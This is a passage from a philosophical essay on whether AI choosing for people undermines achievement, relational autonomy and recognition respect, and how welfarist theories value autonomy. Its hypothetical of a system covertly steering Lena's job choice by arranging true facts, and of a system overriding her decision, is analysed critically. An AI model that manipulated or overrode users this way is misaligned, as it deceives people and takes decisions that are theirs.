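An obvious objection to Bradford's view is that washing clothes with a washboard is difficult, but that hardly seems a reason to get rid of the washing machine. Bradford answers that plenty of people bake bread or brew beer when they could easily buy better, and that what people do in their free time shows what they think is worth doing for its own sake. She thinks people should still use the washing machine, because they have more valuable achievements to pursue, such as a career or a family. This answer works well for someone who spends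 the saved hour on her children. But if she would only spend it watching television, Bradford's view seems to give her some reason to wash her clothes by hand, and many people would say she has no such reason.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Games and the art of agency* deals better with the laundry, because it starts from what the person wants. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's idea that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Marathon runners don't take a taxi to the finish line, because they have no independent wish to be there. Suits contrasted games with *technical activity*, in which people use efficient means to get something they want anyway. Laundry is usually technical activity. But a hobbyist who enjoys old washing methods takes up the goal of clean clothes for the sake of the washing, so using a machine would spoil the activity for her.

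Nguyen also distinguishes *achievement players*, who want to win for its own sake or for money or honour, from *striving players*, who take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen once took up racquetball with his wife and tried hard to win each game. Yet he says it would make sense to refuse free lessons that only he could have, because they would make the games one-sided and dull.

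Better machines threaten players who want to be the best more than players who want an absorbing game. When the Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he explained that he could no longer be the best, since machines had overtaken human players. Being the best was part of what he wanted. Two friends of equal strength can still have an absorbing game of Go, however well a computer plays.

Some tasks lose their point when automated, even though nobody values the struggle itself. Nguyen mentions people who run marathons for their health. A taxi would do nothing for their fitness, just as a student who has a machine write her essay learns little about the subject. A welfarist can easily explain these losses, because the activity was supposed to benefit the person doing it. A harder case is the climber who would still want to have climbed the mountain herself, even if a helicopter ride to the top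 left her just as fit, skilled and happy.

### Achievement at work

Employers mostly pay for results, but many workers also care about having produced them. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021) argued that automation opens "achievement gaps", where people can no longer achieve things in their work that they once could. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) explains that, on their account, the size of an achievement depends on the value of the output, the worker's causal contribution to it, the effort or sacrifice it took, and whether she acted voluntarily. Automation tends to reduce all of these except voluntariness. This can happen even when workers keep their jobs, if they now look after a machine or follow its orders. Danaher and Nyholm describe an Amazon warehouse worker who collects goods along a route planned by an algorithm and doesn't dare to second-guess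 it.

Danaher and Nyholm present achievement gaps as the reverse of "responsibility gaps", in which a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame. In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Tigard (2021) rejects the comparison but shares the broader concern about automation and meaningful work.

Scripter's criticism is more damaging. Automation will plausibly remove some opportunities for achievement, but work as a whole will offer fewer only if automation removes more than it creates. Scripter argues that Danaher and Nyholm haven't shown that it does. New tools can make new achievements possible. Scripter also thinks that the loss people suffer when they become subservient to AI is better described as a loss of autonomy. This seems right about the warehouse. Fetching parcels was never a great achievement, but workers who chose their own route had more say in how they did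 it.

Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther (2023), whom Scripter also discusses, worry that if machines did all the work, people could no longer rationally strive to produce valuable results through their jobs. Nguyen's striving play could replace only part of what they would lose. A doctor might still enjoy diagnosing old cases as puzzles, but solving them wouldn't give her the knowledge that a patient had recovered because of her.

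### When only the result matters

A patient with a tumour wants it removed, and if a robot can do that more safely than a surgeon, the surgeon's pride in operating is a poor reason to refuse the robot. Nobody should want a car to brake late so that the driver has the satisfaction of stopping it, and most people would be glad never to wash dishes again. One might conclude that acting for oneself is a luxury that people care about only when little is at stake.

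The examples are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In each example, the person's aim doesn't include her own part in achieving it. To test this, suppose Lena wakes up to find that someone else has already done a task well. She has everything she wanted if the task was washing the dishes, but not if it was running her marathon. She also lacks something she wanted if the task was writing a letter to her dying father, which is hardly trivial, however good the letter is.

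Whether people value a task only for its result or also for doing it themselves depends on who is doing it and why. Some people enjoy baking bread, for example, while others find it a nuisance. In medicine, a patient may not care who or what performs her operation, but care very much about deciding whether to go through a harsh treatment for a few more months of life.

Who has to live with a worse result also matters. Lena can put up with a heavy loaf because she enjoyed making it. But a surgeon has no right to trade a patient's health for the enjoyment of operating, and a driver has no right to trade pedestrians' safety for the enjoyment of driving.

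Lena might be relieved to wake up and find her job chosen for her, or she might feel that someone had taken something from her, depending on whether she wanted only a good job or also wanted to choose it herself. Either way, most of what Bradford would count as achievement is still ahead of her. The system replaced a week of choosing among three offers, but she still has to become good at the job herself, which can take years.

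### How much help is too much?

Whether a result is a person's own achievement depends less on how much help she gets than on which part of the activity the help replaces. Climbers who use ropes, guides and bottled oxygen still climb the mountain, but a helicopter to the summit replaces the climbing. A novelist who can't use her hands and dictates to a computer relies on technology far more than one who types, but she is just as much the author. A writer who types a one-line idea, has a program produce the plot and the sentences, and changes a few names has done very little of what makes writing a novel an achievement.

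Combining Bradford and Nguyen suggests a rough test. An action remains a person's own to the extent that she still does the part she took it up for, with enough understanding for her judgment to affect the result. Many cases will be unclear, such as that of a novelist who takes an ending from a program and then rewrites half the book to fit it. It would be more accurate to say which parts are hers than to answer yes or no.

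By this test, Lena can accept a lot of help and still choose her own job. If she checks the system's recommendation against what she knows about herself and is willing to reject it, the choice is hers even if she ends up agreeing. But if she would have accepted any job it recommended, she decided to trust the system, which then chose the job for her.

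## How do other people bear on whether a life is one's own?

So far Lena has dealt with the system alone, but people usually make decisions like hers among others who advise them, depend on them or have power over them. Philosophers make two separate claims about such relationships. The first is that they help to cause a person's autonomy, or are even part of what autonomy is, so the way others treat Lena affects whether her life is her own. The second is that deciding together with someone, or facing a decision-maker who recognises one as a person, is valuable in itself, even if it makes nobody more autonomous.

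If relationships matter only because they make people better at governing themselves, a machine that had the same effect would do just as well. But a partner or a judge would be much harder to replace with a machine if part of the value lies in the relationship itself.

### What others contribute

Many feminists at first distrusted the ideal of autonomy because it seemed to glorify a self-made man who needs nobody. Feminist philosophers later developed most accounts of *relational autonomy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes causal from constitutive accounts. On causal accounts, relationships build or damage the abilities a person needs to govern herself. On constitutive accounts, some social condition is part of the definition of autonomy, so someone who doesn't meet it isn't fully autonomous, however well she reflects.

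It is hard to deny that relationships can causally affect a person's autonomy. Paul Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her as mentally unstable. She can still reason well, but she stops believing she is competent to run her life. Christman's test of autonomy depends only on how a person would reflect on her desires, but he could accept that a husband can do this kind of damage.

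Other people can also improve a particular decision. *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy* (Kempt, Colombo and Nagel, 2024) gives the example of a woman choosing health insurance for the next ten years. She scores a premium plan 6 if she falls ill and 3 if she stays healthy, a basic plan 4 and 5, and no insurance 0 and 10. She puts her risk of illness at 20%, so going without insurance has the highest expected value (0 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8), against 4.8 for the basic plan and 3.6 for the premium one. But people are bad at judging such risks. If a doctor who knew her family history persuaded her that the risk was nearer 60%, the premium plan would have the highest expected value, with 4.8 against 4.4 for the basic plan and 4 for no insurance.

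The doctor would have corrected her mistaken belief about risk without changing her scores. A friend who told her what it was like to be ill without insurance might change the scores too. Kempt and colleagues regard such help as support for her autonomy if the final decision reflects her values better. They contrast it with removing one of her options or using incentives to change the payoffs. A good chart or computer program could correct the same mistake, so the help in this example need not come from a person.

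### The wife who always defers

Constitutive accounts are more controversial, and philosophers often test them on Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to a new city for his career. He doesn't give way on other things in return. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Since she seems wholehearted, she passes Frankfurt's test, and many feminists conclude that the test is flawed.

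Marina Oshana holds that autonomy requires actual power over the important affairs of one's life. She says a subservient wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". On her view, a newly released prisoner who would rather be back in prison is autonomous, provided he can reason competently. A woman living under the Taliban isn't autonomous, even if she approves of her situation, because she can't support herself, keep legal custody of her children or travel without a male relative's permission.

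Oshana's account is convincing about the woman under the Taliban, but less so about the Deferential Wife. If the wife has her own salary and could refuse the next move without penalty, it isn't obvious what power she lacks. Christman objects that Oshana has built an egalitarian political ideal into the definition of autonomy. Diana Meyers points out that some people flourish by defying an oppressive society, which suggests that they can be autonomous within it. Others think it disrespectful to tell a competent woman who endorses her way of life that she doesn't govern herself.

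Andrea Westlund argues in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011) that a self-governing person holds herself answerable for her commitments. When someone legitimately asks her to justify the way she lives, she feels that she owes them a response. She doesn't have to win the argument, but she must be open to finding that she can't defend what she does. A wife who defers to her husband can meet this condition. She fails it if her deference goes so deep that she takes every challenge to be meant for him and doesn't expect herself to answer, even if she could.

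In *Answerability*, Natalie Stoljar replies that this may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. One of Benson's examples shows why. A popular, successful eighteen-year-old student feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money trying to change it. She has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance, so she could probably defend her beauty treatments to anyone who asked. Westlund accepts that people can autonomously hold values that harm them. If the student would reconsider when challenged, the value doesn't control her.

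More examples may not settle the dispute, because feminist philosophers have conflicting intuitions about them. One example is a woman who thinks it over and still believes that wives should be submissive. Khader (2020) observes that some philosophers think her case shows that traditional lives can be autonomous, while others think any theory that implies this must be false.

Catriona Mackenzie offers a solution in *Relational autonomy*, dividing autonomy into three dimensions that affect one another. *Self-determination* is having the freedom and opportunities to make important decisions and carry them out, which is Oshana's concern. *Self-governance* is having the skills to do so. *Self-authorisation* is regarding oneself as having the authority to decide how to live, and it is close to what Westlund describes. Other people matter to self-authorisation too. *Safeguarding Vulnerable Autonomy*,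 an article about vulnerable adults who are legally capable of deciding for themselves, points out that a patient can't determine whether others will respect her decisions about her care. To respect those decisions, they have to recognise her authority.

An intelligent Deferential Wife with a salary might do well on self-determination and self-governance but badly on self-authorisation. The woman under the Taliban could show the opposite pattern if she privately has no doubt that her life is hers to run. Mackenzie's scheme leaves it unclear whether either woman is autonomous overall, but it helps identify what each of them needs. The wife may need people who ask her what she wants and take the answer seriously, while the other woman needs different laws.

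Suppose an AI assistant takes the husband's place, and a woman dresses, socialises and moves house as it suggests. If she can switch it off whenever she likes, it has no power over her, so Oshana might well call her autonomous. It would be different if her employer required her to obey it. Westlund's condition is more informative. When her sister asks why she is moving to Leeds, the woman might say that the assistant was right about her last two moves and that she trusts it more than her own nerves. That answer meets the condition, provided she would think again if her sister pointed out that the assistant hadn't been told their mother is ill. But if she tells her sister to ask the assistant, she is deferring as deeply as the wife who refers every question to her husband. Lena can therefore answer for taking the system's pick even if she can't reproduce its statistics, as long as she has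 her own reasons for trusting it.

### Deciding together

Suppose Lena's new job is in another city, and she and her partner, Jonas, have to choose where to live. The system uses its records on both of them to pick a suburb that suits them equally well, the same one they would have chosen after a month of discussion. Letting the system choose seems to save them that month and leave them no worse off.

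Lena may not have the authority to let the system choose. In *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund argues that a person must be able to share the authority she has over her own choices. She does this through *normative powers*, which change what people owe one another, as when she makes a promise or gives consent. If Lena has promised Jonas that they will choose a home together, she no longer has the right to choose it alone, and she can't give a system a right that she doesn't have. An agent that signs a lease on her instructions could therefore help her wrong Jonas even if he ends up liking the suburb. Normative powers also depend on recognition by others. If Jonas says no and Lena dismisses it as a bad mood, he hasn't managed to refuse.

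Even if both of them agree to use the system, they may miss something by not talking. Jonas might want a garden at first and, after hearing how much Lena misses her sister, decide he would rather live near the sister. A system that combined their original preferences might arrive at the same suburb, but Jonas wouldn't have chosen it for Lena's sake, and she wouldn't know he was willing to. A welfarist could explain much of this by *procedural utility*, the well-being people get from how they reach a decision. Someone who thinks joint decisions are valuable in themselves would say deciding together matters even if the couple would be equally happy either way.

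Many happy couples leave the money to one partner and the holidays to the other, so it can't be important to decide everything together. Some joint decisions are also worth very little. The Deferential Wife and her husband always agree about where to live, but only because her preferences don't count. A joint decision has the value in question only if each person's refusal would make a difference, so both need some of the standing that Oshana and Mackenzie describe. A system could help by asking Lena and Jonas separately what they want before either has heard the other's view. They could also agree to let it pick the suburb, and they would then at least have decided together to delegate.

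Relationships are even more central in *ubuntu*, a southern African ethical tradition whose best-known saying is that a person is a person through other persons. Kempt and colleagues note that its philosophers understood people through their relationships before relational autonomy became an established account in Western philosophy. In his 2007 article *Toward an African Moral Theory*, Thaddeus Metz draws a general principle from the tradition: an act is right insofar as it promotes harmony and reduces discord. For Metz, harmony combines a shared identity, in which people think of themselves as "we" and pursue common projects, with solidarity, in which they care about one another's lives and help them go well. Either can exist without the other, as when colleagues work closely together without caring about each other, or when someone gives anonymously to strangers.

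For Metz, Lena and Jonas have a reason to talk that doesn't depend on whether it makes either of them more autonomous. The system might serve their welfare well, but by using it they would pass up a chance to act as a "we". Metz also reports that many Africans think it wrong to make policy despite people's dissent when one could seek consensus. Some would worry that seeking consensus pressures a lone dissenter to give in. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye made a related criticism of Ifeanyi Menkiti, who held that people become persons by being part of a community. Gyekye thought this gave the community too large a role, because individuals can question and reject its values. Metz can reply that bullying someone into agreement isn't solidarity, but this reply helps less when a woman's relatives sincerely care about her and are sure they know what is best for her.

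### Facing the person who decides

A man with chronic back pain who applies for a disability benefit is in a different position from Jonas. He and the official don't share the decision, and they may never meet again. But he might still care whether a person makes the decision.

Susienka's 2026 article *Bearing the Moral Weight* is mainly about judges and doctors, but its argument also seems to apply to him. Suppose an unbiased machine refuses his claim, and the best human assessors would have refused it too. On Susienka's view, the machine still fails to give him *recognition respect*, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as persons. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a decision-maker who understands what the decision means for that particular person, endorses it and bears its moral weight. A machine can't do this because it isn't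 conscious of itself and doesn't share human vulnerability. An official who merely passes on the machine's result doesn't do it either.

Susienka thinks that the people who hand over such decisions also lose something. A judge who has to apply a law to the person in the dock may come to ask whether the law is just, and an official who has to refuse one sick applicant after another might start to question the rules. If they stop making these decisions, they have less occasion to question the laws and rules they work under.

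Part of the argument is weak. Susienka objects that machines judge people by statistics about others who resemble them, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But doctors also rely on what happened to earlier patients, and a patient deciding on an operation has good reason to ask how often it works. The argument about moral weight doesn't depend on this objection, because it would apply equally to a machine that knew everything about the man's back.

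A more serious difficulty is that human officials often don't show recognition respect either. An assessor with twenty minutes and a long form may barely look at the man, and one who despises claimants will treat him worse than a machine would. Susienka could answer that the assessor at least owed him better, so he has someone to reproach. That may not be much comfort if every previous assessor has treated him with contempt. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and doesn't think we should stop them from having one. This suggests that claimants should be able to insist on a human decision or turn it down.

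A machine could assess the medical evidence, and an official could then meet the man, decide whether to endorse the result and explain it to him. Susienka doubts that this would be enough, because officials under pressure would rarely overrule the machine. Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, warns that they could become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they only partly control. The danger is real, but it depends on how an office uses the time the machine saves. If the official gets an hour with each claimant, the claimant may receive more recognition than when the official filled in the form herself.

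Machines can also widen people's relationships. Kempt and colleagues imagine a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion but can't discuss it with her family or most of her friends. A chatbot could help her work out what she wants, plan her finances and find a clinic. The man with back pain could use one to prepare his claim or find other claimants to talk to. But Kempt and colleagues don't think a machine can replace human relationships, since it matches people to profiles and can't take the blame for its mistakes. Their argument gives good reason to think machines can support autonomy, but it doesn't answer Susienka's point, because even with excellent help the man could have his claim refused without any particular person refusing it.

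There is good evidence that people care how an authority treats them. In two studies reported in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993) examined individuals and companies in American federal lawsuits that had to go to arbitration first. The litigants could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. In both studies, their judgments of the procedure's fairness predicted their choice better than the award did, whether the researchers measured the award objectively or by the litigants' own opinion of it. The award still mattered, but much or all of its effect came through judgments of fairness. Litigants who disliked the award were more likely to think the procedure unfair, and so to reject the award.

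Companies relied heavily on fairness too, which suggests that wounded dignity isn't the whole explanation. Lind, Kulik and colleagues propose that people use a *fairness heuristic*, treating a fair procedure as a reason to accept an authority's decision. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) likewise cite findings that link perceived procedural justice to obeying the law and supporting political institutions. None of this shows that the decision-maker has to be human. According to Hensler's *Judging arbitration*, people consider arbitration fair if they can take part, if the arbitrator is unbiased and considers the evidence properly, and if they are treated with dignity. A machine could plausibly let both sides present their case and weigh the evidence evenly, and a polite one might make people feel respected. For Susienka that wouldn't be enough, because the man could feel respected without anyone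 actually respecting him.

European Union law gives him some right to human involvement. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people have a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that have the person's explicit consent or that a law authorises. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so involving a human at the last step doesn't always take a decision outside the rule. The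 AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them, and organisations that use them must assign competent people to do so. These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

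## Can a theory that counts only welfare explain these values?

A welfarist can take seriously Lena's wish to choose her own job and the benefit claimant's wish to have a person decide his case. She can say that both lose welfare when a machine decides. But welfarists explain this loss in different ways, so they disagree about whether Lena still loses welfare if a machine picks a better job than she would and leaves her feeling that she picked it.

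### Knowing best and feeling in control

The weakest explanation is that people usually know their own interests best. Gerald Dworkin points out in his review of Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* that Mill never said this, though many readers attribute it to him. Mill claimed that each person cares most about her own well-being and knows most about her own feelings and circumstances. Either version gives Lena only what Scanlon called the predictive reason for choosing, and that reason now favours the system.

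A more promising explanation is that people enjoy being in control. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) defines procedural utility as the well-being people get from living and acting under processes that support a positive sense of self. The paper traces this well-being to three psychological needs: autonomy, meaning the experience of organising one's own actions; a feeling of competence; and a feeling that others care about and respect us. University staff, for example, are often unhappy when nobody has consulted them about a decision, even if they fully agree with it.

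Frey and colleagues accept that procedural utility is just one more outcome if "outcome" means anything a person values. But they argue that economists mostly model money and other instrumental results, and so leave procedural utility out. Frey and colleagues compare it to transaction costs, which were always costs but became easier to study once economists had a name for them.

Some of their evidence is only loosely about well-being. In a survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels on the morning after a snowstorm. Frey and colleagues suggest that such customers feel exploited. They may, but people can call a price unfair without being less happy, and they can object on behalf of others. Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond outcomes*, tested the idea more directly by looking at political participation and how people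 rated their own well-being. The right to participate raised well-being by giving people a feeling of self-determination and influence, but using the right did not. Perhaps Lena would benefit from having the last word on her job even if she always took the system's advice. But the finding may not carry over, because her decision settles where she works, whereas one vote rarely changes anything.

### Three routes to a job

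Suppose that 7.0 and 7.6 now measure only how satisfying the two jobs are, excluding how Lena feels about the way her job was chosen, and that feeling in control of the choice adds 0.8. She could choose alone or openly delegate the choice to the system.

The third route is covert steering. Lena asks only for information, and everything the system tells her is true, but its designers have arranged the facts so that she will prefer the job it would have picked for her. It lists that job first, starting with the free evenings, and shows her the staff turnover at the other two firms just as she is starting to like them. Lena compares the offers for a week, takes the job, and is proud of having thought it through.

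| How Lena gets the job | The job alone | Adding 0.8 for feeling in control | Adding 0.8 for real autonomy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses alone | 7.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| She openly delegates | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| The system covertly steers her | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

If welfare consists of feelings, covert steering scores highest of the three options, at 8.4, because Lena gets both the better job and the pleasure of choosing. Open delegation comes last, even though nobody deceives her. Most people would think this ranking is wrong.

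A hedonist could reply that Lena might find out. But if finding out would lower her welfare by 2 points, covert steering would still be better for her than choosing alone unless the chance of discovery were above 30%, and a more skilful designer could keep it well below that. The hedonist's view then implies that the deception becomes less objectionable as the deceiver gets better at it, which seems odd.

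Or the hedonist could look for an honest way to produce the same feeling. If having the final say is enough, as Frey and Stutzer's result suggests it might be, a system that openly recommended its pick could give Lena the whole 0.8. She would reach 8.4 without deception if she took the advice. This is a good practical argument for open recommendations, but it only makes honesty as good as covert steering. To explain why honesty is better, a hedonist would have to return to side effects, such as lost trust in advisers.

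### Wanting to decide

Desire theorists can do better, because a desire can go unfulfilled without the person's knowing it. If Lena wants to choose her own job, and not merely to feel that she has, covert steering doesn't give her what she wants. How much this matters depends on how strongly she wants to choose. If the wish is weak, the better job may make up for it, and covert steering will still leave her better off than choosing alone. If she doesn't mind who chooses, she loses nothing by delegating. That seems right for someone who is happy to let a pension fund pick her shares, but less so for the Deferential Wife, who has little wish to decide because she counts her own interests as less important than her husband's.

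Desires can also change, and a theory that adds up satisfied desires may recommend changing them. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined being offered a pill. He is devoted to his spouse Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and the pill would replace these attachments with a desire for things like television and mindless work. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a version in which he would abandon Sam and his other attachments and spend most of his time happily reading science, and his desires over his whole lifetime would be better satisfied. If total lifetime satisfaction is what matters, he should take the pill. A pill that removed Lena's wish to decide could be good for her in the same way, since she could then let the system choose everything and never miss choosing.

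The essay rejects this conclusion in favour of *preference-affecting* views, which hold that it is good to satisfy the preferences people already have, but not good in itself to create new preferences and satisfy them. On these views, the contentment Lena would feel after taking the pill can't make up for frustrating the wishes she has now. This protects her wish to decide, but only because she already has it. If a child raised with machines that chose well never came to want to decide anything, it is hard to see what a preference-affecting theorist could say the child had lost.

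In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) doubts that desire theories are really about welfare. Environmentalists work for results that will come long after they die, and even if people can benefit after death, it is hard to believe that they benefit as much as they care about those results. Darwall suspects that economists and utilitarians moved from counting pleasures to counting preferences because people seem to have a claim to a kind of vote on matters that concern them. If he is right, desire theories appeal to us in Lena's case partly because we think the decision is hers to make, and that thought is not about her welfare.

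### Putting autonomy on the list

The best welfarist explanation is that real autonomy is good for a person, whether or not she enjoys it or wants it. Darwall explains that Bentham could value autonomy only as a means to pleasure or as something people take pleasure in, whereas Mill seems to have regarded it as part of happiness itself. An objective-list theorist can follow Mill. In the last column of the table, real autonomy is worth 0.8 and the feeling of control is worth nothing. Choosing alone then comes first, at 7.8, and when Lena is steered, she gains nothing from falsely believing that she was in charge. Welfare alone can therefore explain why someone might sensibly turn down a better job in order to choose for herself.

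The ranking is fragile, though, because the table gives open delegation no credit for autonomy. Lena's decision to delegate can be her own if she understands what she is handing over and can take it back. If delegating received more than a quarter of the 0.8, it would score above 7.8 and overtake choosing alone, and covert steering would come last. So a list theorist can explain what is wrong with covertly steering Lena more securely than why Lena should choose unaided.

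Most list theorists would also count pleasure, including the pleasure of feeling in control. Choosing alone would then start at 7.8 and covert steering at 8.4, so real autonomy would have to be worth more than 0.6 by itself to reverse the order. We couldn't find out whether it is by surveying Lena, because she would give the same answers whether she had chosen freely or the system had steered her, just as someone in Nozick's experience machine would report a life full of achievements. Experiments can measure what people give up to keep a decision, and so how much they want control, but not how good control is for them. List theorists therefore have to rely on judgment about cases, as their opponents do.

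### Can welfarism absorb anything?

If welfarists can add an item to the list whenever a critic produces a difficult case, it is hard to see what could count against their theory. In *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1999) define well-being to include material comfort, aesthetic fulfilment, feelings for other people and anything else a person might value, "however intangible". They would count a taste for fairness in the same way as a taste for fine wine, giving it whatever weight people place on it. Presumably they would treat Lena's taste for making her own decisions the same way. Their 2002 book, *Fairness Versus Welfare*, was criticized in a review for "empty tautological claims".

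The complaint has some force against such a broad definition. Like a desire theory, the definition has trouble explaining sacrifice, since it implies that Lena would give up no welfare by taking the less satisfying job at the hearing-aid firm. But the definition isn't completely empty. It still implies that Lena's choosing for herself has no importance if neither she nor anyone else cares about it, which a follower of Kant would deny.

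Welfarists can escape the charge by saying what makes something good *for* a person. On Darwall's own account, something is good for Lena if it would be rational to want it for her sake, out of sympathetic concern. A friend who cared about her might wish she would take the easier job while admiring her for refusing it, so this account allows that she could be sacrificing some of her welfare by refusing. Autonomy could still be part of her welfare, since people who care about their friends usually want them to run their own lives. But a welfarist who accepts this restriction has to argue for each item on the list, and some of what Lena values won't be on it.

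### The garden chair

Sen gave weight to the process of choosing without having to call it welfare. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he imagined a guest who arrives at a garden party and quickly spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if the host told him to sit in it. But if the host leaves the choice to him, he won't rush for it and ends up in another.

An economist who looked only at where the guest sits would find the guest's preferences inconsistent, because he seems to like the best chair most in one case but not in the other. Sen called the final distribution of chairs the *culmination outcome*. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes how the distribution came about, and in particular who chose. Sitting in the best chair because the host insisted is then a different outcome from sitting in it after rushing to claim it. The guest can consistently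 prefer the best chair to an ordinary one when the host insists, but prefer an ordinary chair when he would have to grab the best one.

So a person can care about the process and still maximise. Maximising only requires Lena to choose an option that she ranks no lower than any other available to her, and her ranking can cover comprehensive outcomes. She could rank a job she chose herself first, a slightly better job that the system openly accepted for her second, and that same better job last if the system had steered her into it.

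A welfarist can't accept every such ranking. Welfarism, unlike maximising in itself, requires her to treat two comprehensive outcomes as equally good if everyone's welfare is the same in both, as she does with the four women who all end up at 7.6.

Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, makes a similar move in ethics. He includes among an act's consequences some that depend on the attitude behind it, such as the respect one person gives another by acting respectfully. A consequentialist who accepts this can object to steering Lena even if Lena never finds out and enjoys her job, because the designers fail to give her respect. But a consequentialist who values that respect for its own sake is no longer a welfarist.

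### For whose sake?

People who agree that autonomy is part of welfare can still disagree about whether that is the only reason it matters. Darwall imagines a middle-aged woman staying with her parents. They consider her welfare carefully, including the benefit to her of making her own decisions, and conclude that she would still be better off if they nagged her into eating her broccoli. Darwall thinks they are almost certainly wrong, but that even being right wouldn't justify the nagging. Parents may treat a small child's protests only as evidence about her welfare, but an adult has the authority to demand, within limits, that others let her make her own choices, and the woman's parents fail to respect that authority.

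The essay on replaceable desires raises a doubt about this sort of view. If manipulating someone really would be better for her, it seems strange to forbid it on her behalf. Darwall could reply that the daughter's complaint is that her parents took over a decision that was hers, not that they made her life go worse. Similarly, I may owe you your book back even if you would be better off not reading it, and you can choose to let me keep it.

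Groll (2012) explains in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* how such a claim differs from a benefit. Bob is in hospital after a stroke and needs surgery to place a feeding tube. He understands the small risks and large benefits but decides that the operation isn't worth it, so his doctor shouldn't operate. Carl needs the same operation and also refuses, but he is confused about where he is and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, so someone else has to decide for him. That person may conclude that it would be best not to operate, perhaps because forcing surgery on Carl would traumatise him, or because it is good for him to have some say over his own life.

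Both men's refusals settle the matter, but in different ways. Carl's refusal matters as part of his good, and it could be outweighed if the operation would do him enough good. Groll calls a will like Carl's *substantially decisive*. Bob's will is *structurally decisive*, because it excludes the doctor's opinion about his good from the decision instead of being one more item for her to weigh. Groll also thinks that self-determination is part of Bob's welfare, so one can accept the list theorist's account of what is good for Bob and still deny that his good is the reason the doctor must stop.

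This difference becomes more important as machines improve. If autonomy is one of Lena's goods, worth 0.8 points, a system whose pick was better by 2 points could serve her welfare by accepting the job over her objection, unless the objection itself changed the sum. If her refusal is decisive whatever the sum, the larger gain gives *her* a better reason to say yes but doesn't entitle anyone else to ignore her when she says no. This doesn't mean that she should always choose for herself. She can trade her autonomy for a better job, because her claim is against other people and she can waive it.

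Groll's account also helps with covert steering, which need not go against anything Lena has decided. In one of his examples, Sabina secretly pays off the debts of her friend Ernest. He would be very upset if he knew, but it has never occurred to him that someone might do this, so Sabina isn't acting against his will. She still acts paternalistically, because she never treats the matter as his to settle. The designers who arranged Lena's facts do much the same.

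### Promoting autonomy or respecting it

Suppose one of Lena's offers comes with an expensive training course, and she would have to repay the fees if she left within five years. She understands the terms and wants the job anyway. The system could decline the offer for her. She would lose one choice now, but for the next five years she could change jobs, move city or go back to university without having to repay the fees.

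Someone who wants to *promote* autonomy wants as much of it as possible, so she has a reason to approve of the override if it really would leave Lena with more. Someone else may think we should *respect* autonomy, which means this decision belongs to Lena even if she uses it to narrow her later options. Both may care more about Lena's autonomy than about anything else in her life.

Writers on medicine have debated real versions of this case. Levy (2014), in *Forced to be free*, argues that biases in reasoning make it harder for patients to pursue their most important goals, and that doctors can best promote patients' autonomy by limiting their freedom to choose. Caplan (2008), in *Denying autonomy in order to create it*, considers forcing treatment on addicts. Addiction may already have weakened a person's ability to govern himself, so a short period of forced treatment could plausibly restore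 more autonomy than it takes away. But that is partly an empirical claim, and critics of court-ordered treatment worry that coercion makes people's lives less stable and deters them from seeking care voluntarily. It is also easier to justify overriding an addict during a craving, who may be closer to Carl than to Bob, than to justify overriding Lena, who has no such impairment.

It would help if Lena had agreed to the override beforehand. Some psychiatric patients sign *Ulysses contracts*, which authorise compulsory care during a later crisis. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes this as self-paternalism, and as more attractive than paternalism imposed by others. But the carer may then have to detain or medicate a patient who has changed her mind and is probably still competent. Her earlier consent doesn't remove the conflict between respecting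 what she wants now and carrying out what she decided then.

The disagreement is sharper when different people's autonomy is at stake. Darwall imagines a case where seeing you interfere with A's choice would shock B into leaving C's choice alone. There will be one interference either way, so someone who only wants to minimise interference has no reason to hold back. But if A has a claim against you, you have a reason not to interfere with A, even though B will then interfere with C. Pettit's description of this attitude is less flattering. He thinks people who honour respect instead of promoting it are promoting their own respectful behaviour, whatever happens to respect overall.

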